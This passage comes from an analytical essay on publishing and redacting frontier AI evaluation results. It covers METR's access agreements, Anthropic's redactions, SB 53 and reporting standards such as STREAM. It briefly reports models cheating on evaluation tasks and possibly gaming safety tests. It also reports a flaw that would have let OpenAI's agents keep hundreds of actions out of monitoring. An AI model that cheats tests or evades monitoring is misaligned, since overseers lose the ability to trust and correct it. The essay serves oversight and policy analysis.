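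When decisiveness is low, chance matters so much that cutting corners is not worth the risk, and the race is safe in all three situations. As decisiveness rises, private knowledge is at first the most dangerous, because competitors may wrongly believe they are behind. Public knowledge becomes the most dangerous only when decisiveness is high, because competitors who know they are level will then take risks for a small edge. Emery-Xu and colleagues caution against relying on any one model, including their own. If AI systems that build better AI systems could make a small lead permanent, the race would be decisive and the case for secrecy would be stronger than it was a few years ago.

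Evaluators can justify keeping test questions secret because the questions might leak into training data, but publishing the scores does no harm. The secrecy can be temporary, because evaluators can release old questions when they replace them. Outsiders can't check whether hidden questions are any good, but an evaluator can reduce this problem by showing a sample or letting an independent reviewer inspect the set.

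Results that attract investment are the most difficult case, because the harm comes from people who understand the result well enough to act on it. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, an essay whose writer contributed a task to METR's suite, describes a January 2026 article by two partners at Sequoia, a large venture capital firm. The partners called long-running AI agents the one exponential curve to bet on, cited METR's data, and predicted that by 2037 agents would reliably do work that takes human experts a century. The essay compares METR's chart to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Gordon Moore called the law a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies invested to keep up with it.

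A reader replied that METR first published the chart in March 2025, so it can't have caused the progress of the models already on it, and that capabilities depend on computing power rather than belief. But companies need investors to pay for computing power, and the chart may have influenced later models. Nobody has measured how much it affected investment. Restricting publication because of this possible effect on investment would go too far. The same reasoning would justify hiding the headline figure from everyone for as long as investors might care, and would apply more strongly the more accurate the figure was. Governments would lose the evidence, while investors could still get private demonstrations from the companies.

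### Christiano's case for sharing

The argument that measurement speeds up a dangerous technology is older than METR's chart. Paul Christiano, who had encouraged the creation of ARC Evals, answered it in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He argues that publishing tasks, results and detailed accounts of what AI agents can and can't do lowers the risk from powerful AI, even if it also increases investment. His argument also covers publishing small improvements in agent design that evaluators can't easily separate from the results.

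He thinks the benefit comes mainly from correcting underestimates. A developer that underestimates its model will spend too little on security against theft. Even a careful developer may wrongly assume that a model can't tell a test from real use. Governments respond to dangerous capabilities, so clear evidence of them matters more to policymakers than to engineers who use the models every day. He thinks a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of per cent.

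Christiano thinks the harm is smaller, for several reasons. The people pushing hardest for progress are already enthusiastic, and shortages of chips and trained staff limit what more enthusiasm can do. Early progress also uses up easy gains that would otherwise have come later. If speeding up AI agents by a day now slows progress by *r* days later, and a day later is worth *v* times as much as a day now, the later benefit is *r* × *v* times the harm now. He guesses 0.5 for *r* and 2 for *v*, which makes the two equal. He would accept anything from 0 to 0.9 for *r*, so with *v* at 2 the benefit could be anywhere from zero to 1.8 times the harm. For policy work he expects later days to be worth considerably more than twice as much as days now.

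He makes what he calls a wild guess that the benefits of sharing are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration. He gives no data for this ratio and says the post is not a complete or convincing argument. His stronger point is that limiting public understanding could itself be catastrophic, so there is "no default 'safe' option". MLCommons was right that nobody can recall a published result, but withholding a result can also have effects that can't be undone, such as when a legislature votes without it.

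Readers who replied to Christiano's post disagreed most with his supporting argument that AI agents built from language models are unusually safe because they work in steps that people can follow. One critic expected companies to train agents end to end on complicated tasks, which would make them hard to audit. This objection has held up better than Christiano's hope that such agents might reach human-level usefulness before serious cheating appeared. In June 2026, METR could not settle on a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. But the same critic still thought that sharing information about capabilities was good overall, and Christiano replied that his case for sharing didn't depend on the claim about agents.

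Another reader worried that laboratories would compete for the best score, and suggested publishing only the highest result on each task across all models. ARC Evals had already published the number of agents that completed each task, which also makes it hard to compare companies. Publishing only the highest result is aimed at one specific harm and still tells the public what AI can do. But it hides which company's model is the most dangerous, which a regulator or a customer may need to know.

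Two further objections concern the future. Trading a day now for half a day later assumes that the next big advance will not be disastrous, and one reader did not think anyone could assume this. Another pointed out that an evaluator might one day accidentally discover a method that made models much stronger, and should plan for this. Both objections are stronger now than in 2023 and are reasons to reconsider the policy as models improve, but neither supports withholding an uncertain score because people might misread it.

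### Cotra's case for open evidence

Christiano's argument concerns what models can do. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) extends the case for openness to the harder question of whether companies are keeping their models under control. Cotra argues that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies report good results on tests of their models' behaviour, but their training may have taught the models to do well on those tests. Company claims about safety are also "far too high-level and imprecise" for an outside auditor to confirm or refute.

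Cotra thinks that talk of auditing is premature. Readers can rely on an accountant's signature on a company's accounts because accountants agree on how to check accounts. Evaluators have no such agreement on how to judge whether a model is safe. She would instead have them publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can judge the conclusions for themselves and need to trust only that the evaluators are not lying.

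Cotra argues that openness would also let competitors learn from one another. Social and legal obstacles make it hard for rival companies to share details privately, so their researchers read each other's public reports, which seldom give enough detail for others to copy the work. Outside scientists could help set standards, and they have less to gain from speed than company employees do. The public could also see which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies that gave them access.

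Someone who favours restriction can reply that if nobody knows how to measure the risk, publishing estimates of it looks premature too. But the history of METR's time horizon is evidence for Cotra's side. Outsiders could find faults in the measure because METR had published its data. If METR had waited for a settled method before publishing, it would have missed much of the criticism that improved its method.

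Few newspaper readers will study an appendix on methods, so open evidence protects them only if scientists and journalists study it for them. Cotra hopes that competitors will copy each other's safety practices, but an account of how a company trains and monitors its models may also help rivals build faster. She accepts that evaluators will have to redact some commercial secrets. When METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, it published a description of its methods but not its prompts or code.

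Redacting the evidence behind a conclusion can leave readers less able to judge it than her argument requires. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's November report, says the report led many people to expect faster progress. One of the report's conclusions was that METR had seen no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic had redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

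## Who can withhold or redact a result today

Anthropic could remove METR's analysis of bottlenecks because the terms of METR's access allowed it. Anyone can test a released model, but evaluators need the developer's permission to study an unreleased model or a company's internal records. Developers attach conditions to that permission, mostly through contracts, and the law so far adds little.

### Vetoes, redactions and the right to mention them

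A developer with a veto can stop an outside report from being published, while one with only a redaction right can remove information but can't block the rest. Some redaction rights cover anything that is not already public, and others cover only listed categories, such as customer data. The evaluator may in return have the right to tell readers that the developer made redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material.

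Unless evaluators have the right to say when a developer has removed evidence, readers can't tell a complete report from one that has lost its main evidence. Suppose evaluators publish ten reports, and developers have cut important evidence from two. Readers who don't know which two must treat all ten with some suspicion. If the evaluators can identify the two, readers can rely on the other eight.

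A veto can distort the public record even if every published report is complete, because a blocked report usually leaves no trace. Anthropic could have stopped METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or redacted any part of it. The reviewers report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its comments led to small changes but altered none of their conclusions. This is reassuring about their review, but we can't infer from it how Anthropic would have treated a hostile one.

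METR has published harsh reviews of Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. It published its original review alongside an updated one that accounted for Anthropic's planned corrections, so readers could see its criticism of the uncorrected report.

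A developer can also keep evidence from readers without redacting anything. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the February report contained no redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to comment on. But the report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and the staff survey, which Anthropic only summarised. METR did not assess whether leaving out the underlying material was appropriate.

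Evaluators also keep some of their own information confidential. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed", and the policy also covers its relationships with laboratories and its funding. An evaluator can still describe what it withholds. When a reader asked about the redactions in METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato said they were details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report, and that none had affected the conclusions.

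### The terms at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

METR set out its approach to risk assessment on 14 October 2026. Under its minimum standard for transparency, as METR applied it the next month, a developer may redact information, but METR may disclose that the developer did so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. METR also has a more demanding standard, transparency of evidence, which is close to the openness that Cotra argues for.

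The day after METR set out its approach, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Anthropic said it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its approach is to let evaluators see the material and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. Evaluators must not hold shares in the company.

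UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes three levels of access:

- At the lowest level, evaluators carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit, is one of them.
- At the middle level, they receive more information and can publish without approval.
- At the highest level, so far only METR's, they work almost as employees do.

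The six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks. It has given up the right to block METR's publications and can ask for removals only in narrow categories, which CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists as "customer data, privileged information and certain model architecture details". METR can describe each removal in general terms and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks.

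The lowest level gives the company the most control in biology, where published details could do the most damage. But a veto gives more control than this danger requires, because it lets Anthropic withhold a SecureBio report's finding as well as any hazardous steps. A right to redact would be enough to remove those steps.

In an earlier pilot, OpenAI gave evaluators similar access but weaker rights. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the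 evaluators have not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. They also gave OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information and could not independently disclose any redactions. The evaluators expect more openness in future evaluations, and OpenAI has promised an arrangement like Anthropic's.

Google's nearest counterpart is the first Frontier Risk Report, described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public report, but according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, they "had no editorial control". METR could therefore base its conclusions on all the evidence, including any that the companies kept out of the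 public report.

The terms of the other four arrangements differ as follows:

| Assessment | Developer's power over the text | What METR could tell readers about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pilot, July to August 2026 | Publication of a broad summary only; redaction of sensitive information | Nothing on its own initiative |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Veto; redaction of any part | It stated that there were none |
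| Study of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redaction of any non-public information | That there were some, and whether findings depended on them |
| Near-employee access at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Redaction in narrow categories; no veto | What kind they were, and whether it thought them justified |

### Twice as fast

The November study shows how a redaction right can affect an important result. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI doing part of the research. If AI systems help build better AI systems faster, dangerous capabilities could arrive suddenly. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. They conducted about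 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

METR's benchmark figure of 1.9 comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On that index, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or assumptions about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that changing the assumption about task difficulty gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR found most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The data therefore do not firmly rule out a speed-up of only 10 per cent.

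The estimate also depends on the starting point. METR's figure fell to 1.4 when the analysis included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. A low starting point matters because the result is a ratio. If scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 a year afterwards, the ratio is 1.9. If the true earlier rate was 13.5 points, the same recent rate gives a ratio of 1.4.

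METR's overall judgement of about double, with a range of 1.3 to 3, also rests on interviews and internal data and applies only to well-specified tasks. The team was not unanimous. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

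If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, so AI multiplied it by about 1.7. At the ends of METR's range, the same calculation gives multipliers of about 1.2 and 2.1. Uncertainty about the 80 per cent figure would widen this range further.

Adding newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9, a correction that outsiders could not have made from public information. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace.

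### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. It could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but not most of the key evidence behind them. A summary replaced even the detailed description of the data METR had seen. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide.

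Apart from the redactions, the evidence was limited because Anthropic refused a small number of METR's requests for data. Brinsa notes that METR also did not ask to try the unreleased models and did not receive access to them. A right to disclose redactions would not tell readers whether the evidence METR never obtained would have changed the findings.

The missing material probably matters most to the lower end of the range. METR's range starts at 1.3, but METR based that judgement partly on evidence that outsiders can't see. With only the published analysis, an outsider can't exclude a ratio of 1.1. The full report would not have settled the matter, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. But the redactions kept other specialists from seeing that evidence, and they might have interpreted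 it differently.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ETV Bharat. He accepted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this makes METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers METR worries about. He called this a trade-off that the company was still weighing.

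The roadmap argument is strongest for redacting the causes of acceleration, which METR's full analysis divided among computing power, data and better algorithms. It is weaker for redacting estimates of total acceleration, but METR said the redactions also limited what it could communicate about more detailed estimates. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, which gave it reasons unrelated to safety to control such information. Nothing public shows that these reasons influenced the redactions.

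METR itself made the most important objection, that the public must rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says fewer redactions would have been better but accepts them as a condition of getting any report. It also endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the evidence. The suggestion is a good reply to the roadmap argument, which gives a reason to keep the material from competitors but not from legislators who can read it in confidence.

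Critics quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* objected less to the redactions than to Anthropic's conduct. They found it contradictory for the company to campaign for AI safety while speeding up towards a threshold that many people consider dangerous. Their complaint concerns the finding, which Anthropic allowed METR to publish.

The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October did not apply to this study, which McCandlish said had begun well before the new arrangement and was separate from it. Under the new terms, evidence about data or algorithms would not obviously count as customer data, legal advice or model architecture, so a similar study might contain much more. This could still be disputed, because Anthropic's announcement names compute and training information as things it can't share publicly. If Anthropic insisted on the same redactions,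 METR could at least say it thought they were unjustified.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with a version that included the private material. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

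METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, and it considered "roughly two" more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than any reasonable margin of error for such a figure. If the estimate were as likely to be too low as too high, the probability that the true figure exceeded 2 would be only slightly below one half. Anthropic expected its estimate to be too high, so it would have put the probability lower, but "not yet" suggests one much closer to zero.

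The boundary matters because Anthropic's safety policy has thresholds for how much AI speeds up research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models was low as of 15 July. But METR thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

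In this case, Anthropic published the firm statement but withheld its uncertainty. Even careful readers of the public version had no way to discover that the company was unsure, and would have been misled. A rule requiring developers to publish the range alongside the claim would have corrected this without revealing anything about Anthropic's research methods.

McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of its progress "in the coming weeks", including how it stands relative to its safety policy. Anthropic could use the analysis to correct the August wording, but outsiders would see METR's redacted evidence only if the company chose to include it.

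### How the result travelled

Press reports covered both the doubling and the redactions but left out some qualifications. The Associated Press story opened by saying that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, and mentioned the limit to "well-specified tasks" only further down. METR's comparison was also slightly different, with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. More seriously, ETV Bharat reported that researchers "found there were no 'bottlenecks'" holding back progress. METR had written that it did not see evidence of significant bottlenecks in the next 12 months, that its view had changed several times and that it might have missed some. Without the redacted analysis, reporters could not judge how thoroughly METR had looked for bottlenecks.

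The Indian Express listed "Pace of progress has doubled" as its first key takeaway but quoted the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 immediately afterwards. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German-language republication on uncutnews.ch, added a foreword by an editor, Patrick Wood, who counted 153 uses of "acceleration" in the report. He took it as a reason to shorten the doubling time of his own measure of AI capability from 3.1 to 3.0 months. But a ratio between two growth rates doesn't give a doubling time, and the number of times a word appears isn't evidence of how fast AI is improving.

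How surprising the result was depended on what readers already believed. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the question closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But about six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. METR's report gave readers who trusted that figure an independent confirmation and a somewhat higher estimate. The confirmation was the main news for readers who discounted the company's claims, and they also lost the most from the redactions.

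### Biological tests and attention hazards

The details of biological evaluations may help someone make a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has proposed three tiers of disclosure for these evaluations. Access would be narrower for details more useful to an attacker. A developer could then publish an evaluation's conclusion, describe its method to specialists and share the test questions with almost no one.

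The Forum also takes account of attention hazards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term for the danger of drawing attention to an idea, even one that is already public. If an evaluator announces that a model is most useful at one step in growing a virus, an attacker learns which step to concentrate on, even if every fact about that step is in a textbook. Redacting the model's answers would not remove this hazard, because the finding itself identifies the step. The evaluator would have to report the finding more vaguely, perhaps as a result for the whole process.

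An attention hazard is one of the few good reasons for withholding a finding as well as the evidence for it. But it does not justify withholding figures on the grounds that the public will misread them, because the attacker in the example understood the result correctly.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, contains the clearest American rules on publication. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. When such a developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

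A developer may redact the documents it publishes under this law as needed to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the justification for it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This resembles METR's right to mention redactions, except that the company describes its own redactions.

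Uncertainty is not a permitted ground for redaction. A developer can't lawfully black out a result in such a document merely because the confidence interval is wide or journalists might misunderstand it. But the law requires only summaries, so a company can report a single score without its interval. That omission doesn't count as a redaction, so the company doesn't have to justify it.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. The ban exempts good-faith statements that are reasonable in the circumstances. It would therefore be hard to challenge a company for a phrase such as "not yet by a factor of 2" if its best estimate was below 2.

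These duties don't cover most of METR's November evidence, because it concerned the pace of research and came partly from models that Anthropic had not released. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months, but they don't have to publish the summaries.

The European Union distinguishes more sharply between what the regulator sees and what the public sees. Its AI Act sets binding duties for the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each such model, including reports by outside evaluators as far as confidentiality agreements allow. They publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce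 systemic risk, and they may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

A European official can therefore read evidence that a newspaper reader can't. This answers part of the roadmap argument, because the official can compare evidence from several companies without revealing it to their competitors. But outside scientists can't correct the official's mistakes the way they corrected METR's time horizons, and under the code, the company prepares the public summary.

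New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have made developers keep records of their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. Later amendments brought the law close to California's, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks and summaries of risk assessments. New York requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for incidents that pose no immediate danger to life. Neither state gives outside evaluators the right to publish a finding over the developer's objection, so evaluators who want that right still have to negotiate it before the work starts.

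## Reporting guidelines and professional standards for evaluations

Reporting guidelines list what a published result must state, such as how many questions the test had. Professional standards help readers decide whether to trust an evaluator by setting rules for conduct, such as refusing any fee that depends on the result. One can't replace the other, because an evaluator who owned shares in the developer could still follow a reporting guideline, and an independent evaluator could still publish a score of 83 per cent without saying how many questions the test had.

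### STREAM

Developers of leading AI models usually publish a model report, or system card, that describes a new model and summarises its safety tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for the parts of these reports that deal with chemical and biological weapons. Although the name stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports", STREAM is a reporting guideline in the sense used here, because it applies only to the report, not to how the tests are run.

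The three lead authors each wrote a draft, starting from an earlier checklist by their colleague Luca Righetti, and then merged them. They sent the result to 23 outside experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people then used a near-final version to score two real model reports, so that the team could find and reword criteria that readers interpreted differently. Some of the authors work for METR and SecureBio, which carry out evaluations, so they know what a report needs but also have an interest in how reports are judged.

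STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | Example of what a report must state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | What score would show that the model has, or lacks, the dangerous capability |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions there were, and how often graders agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which version of the model was tested, and with which safeguards on |
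| Model performance | 3 | The average or best score, with a measure of uncertainty |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did on the test, or why there is no such comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion |

A report earns one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion. Half a point requires a stated minimum, and a full point requires more detail. For the uncertainty criterion, the minimum is a confidence interval with its level, or another suitable measure such as a standard error. To earn the full point, the report must also give the number of runs and print the uncertainty in the text, in a table or as clear labels on a graph.

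Some criteria are alternatives, so between 19 and 23 normally apply to any one test. For example, a test that a program grades doesn't need a description of human graders, and a report that compares the model with human experts doesn't have to explain why it has no comparison. If 23 criteria apply and a report fully meets eight, partly meets six and misses nine, it earns 11 points. That total doesn't show which criteria the report missed. Leaving out the number of questions lowers the total by as much as leaving out what score would have counted as dangerous, although readers can sometimes look up the number of questions and can never reconstruct the danger threshold.

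A report can earn full marks on STREAM's uncertainty criterion with an interval that ignores the choice of questions, because STREAM lets the evaluator choose the measure. One of its sample answers gives a mean score of 47.3 per cent over ten runs, with a 95 per cent interval of 42.1 to 52.5. Another gives the standard deviation of the same score as 8.2 points. Dividing 8.2 by the square root of ten and going two standard errors each way produces almost exactly the published interval, so it reflects only how much the score varied from run to run. On a test of 48 questions, the number in another of the samples, the interval for performance on similar questions could be as wide as 34 to 61. STREAM could fix this by also requiring reports to state what the interval covers.

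The last group of criteria is the most relevant to over-reading. A report must state whether the developer had any notable uncertainties or disagreements when interpreting the results. It must also say how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, and predict how the model's performance might improve over the next few months. STREAM does not apply to measurements of research speed, but a similar rule would have caught Anthropic's August statement that AI had "not yet" doubled the pace of its research, when its private analysis was that a doubling was plausible.

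McCaslin and colleagues also allow a developer to leave out hazardous details without losing points if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and the report includes that body's statement about them. A specialist can then check the evidence without the report revealing it to attackers. But this works only if the independent body has the time and expertise to check, and readers would learn very little from a statement that merely confirms receipt.

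A high STREAM score does not indicate whether a model is safe or whether the test was sound. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a report on a badly flawed evaluation can comply fully if it gives outsiders enough information to see the flaws. The first version of STREAM covers only benchmarks, not experiments that measure how much a model helps people carry out a task.

### What three model reports left out

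Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three came out in spring 2025, before STREAM existed, so the study shows how companies reported without a checklist. Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were unusually detailed. Some other companies had published no report on their best models, or too little about biological tests for a useful comparison.

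Together, the three reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria in the study's summary, eight of them fully. These totals count the best result from any report on each criterion, so each individual test did worse. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one laboratory test, but 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions. The Claude 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. Companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. For a virology test, for example, the Gemini report gave labelled confidence intervals but no human scores, while the other two gave human scores but no intervals.

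None of the reports included a sample question, full details of how testers drew out the model's abilities, or the results that would have led the company to a different conclusion. The Claude 4 report described one private 33-question test only as covering biological weapons and steps towards making them, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested memory or planning. With so few questions, a score near 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

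The o3 report shows how an accurate figure can mislead. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, the same as the earlier o1. A reader would reasonably conclude that o3 was no better at troubleshooting virology experiments. But OpenAI had asked the models to pick a single correct answer, while SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. The easier format may have reached a ceiling that hid the difference. SecureBio published its recommended method after the o3 report appeared, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it, but it could have warned readers with a sentence on the format and what it might hide.

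Reed and colleagues ran into the same problem. To show why human comparisons matter, they added expert scores to Google's chart and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. For the virology test, though, the experts' score came from a harder format than the model's. They disclose this in a note under the chart, but a reader who saw only the chart would think the model had a clearer lead than the evidence supports.

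Three of STREAM's authors did the scoring. For most tests, two of them scored independently, and all three then settled disagreements, by majority vote if necessary. They also sent their judgments to the companies and considered any objections. They accept that reasonable people could score some items differently, and that three reports from a few months can't represent the whole industry. Their impression was that model reports had been getting more detailed.

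Documentation is incomplete well beyond biology. EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers* describes a public catalogue that gathers published scores and marks what each publisher left out. About 3 per cent of the scores in it have complete documentation of the test set-up, meaning enough detail to run the test again, including the prompts, the settings and the version of the testing software. Many of the other 97 per cent may still be accurate, but outsiders can't easily check them.

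### What the government documents add

The main American document is NIST's AI 800-2, which covers tests graded by a program or another model. NIST published a first draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft explains how to choose a benchmark, run it, and analyse and report the results. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, it recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and qualifying the claims drawn from them.

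NIST AI 800-2 is written mainly for technical staff, which suits instructions on running a test but is less suitable for the final report. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that people outside the field increasingly rely on evaluation results to certify systems, check compliance with regulations and price insurance. Some of these readers, such as underwriters, may not know what a standard error is. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) adds research on the reliability of AI agents, which an average score can hide.

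The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote its July 2026 document for outside evaluators who run existing tests. It recommends reporting standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals (ranges that contain the true value with a stated probability, given the evaluator's assumptions). That advice appears in a list of problems to check for when debugging a test, and the document does not cover how to interpret results. The network gives much more thorough advice on what to record. It recommends that evaluators keep full logs, the exact model version, the company that served the model and the version of the code, and note any sign that the model detected it was being tested. These records would let an outsider recompute an interval that the evaluator had got wrong.

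The network's glossary also calls preregistration best practice. An evaluator who preregisters a study writes down the plan, and even drafts the report, before testing the model. This prevents the evaluator from deciding what a good score is after seeing one. It is also the main defence against publishing only flattering results, because anyone can compare the plan with what was published.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute gives fuller guidance on interpretation. It proposes that every evaluator report at least the test's purpose and method, the model and settings, the limits on what the results mean, and any conflicts of interest. The limits include whether the benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models all score too highly for it to separate them. Evaluators should also say how far people checked an automated grader's work. The date of the questions can matter too, since a test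 that asks who is prime minister of Canada may mark a model wrong for giving the latest answer.

The institute would give the least detail to the public, more to trusted bodies such as governments, and the most to developers who have to fix a fault. It expects evaluators to make more use of report templates and points to one from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but it warns that rigid templates can encourage people to game them. Evaluators using a template might also include an interval in every report without considering whether it is the right one.

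| Document | What it recommends on uncertainty | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | An interval or standard error, plus the number of runs for full marks | No |
| AI 800-2, by NIST | Intervals or standard errors, and qualified claims | No, a draft of voluntary practices |
| Best practice of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals | No |
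| Advice of the Canadian AI Safety Institute | Confidence intervals for almost all evaluations, with other known limits | No |

The EU comes closest to making evaluation standards mandatory. The network notes that the EU's voluntary code of practice requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This means the test must support the conclusions drawn from it, the results must hold outside the test, and others must be able to repeat it.

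All four documents recommend some measure of uncertainty, so an evaluator who publishes a score without one in late 2026 can't plausibly claim that experts disagree about whether it is needed. None of the four gives the public a remedy when an evaluator leaves it out.

### AEF-1 and the conduct of evaluators

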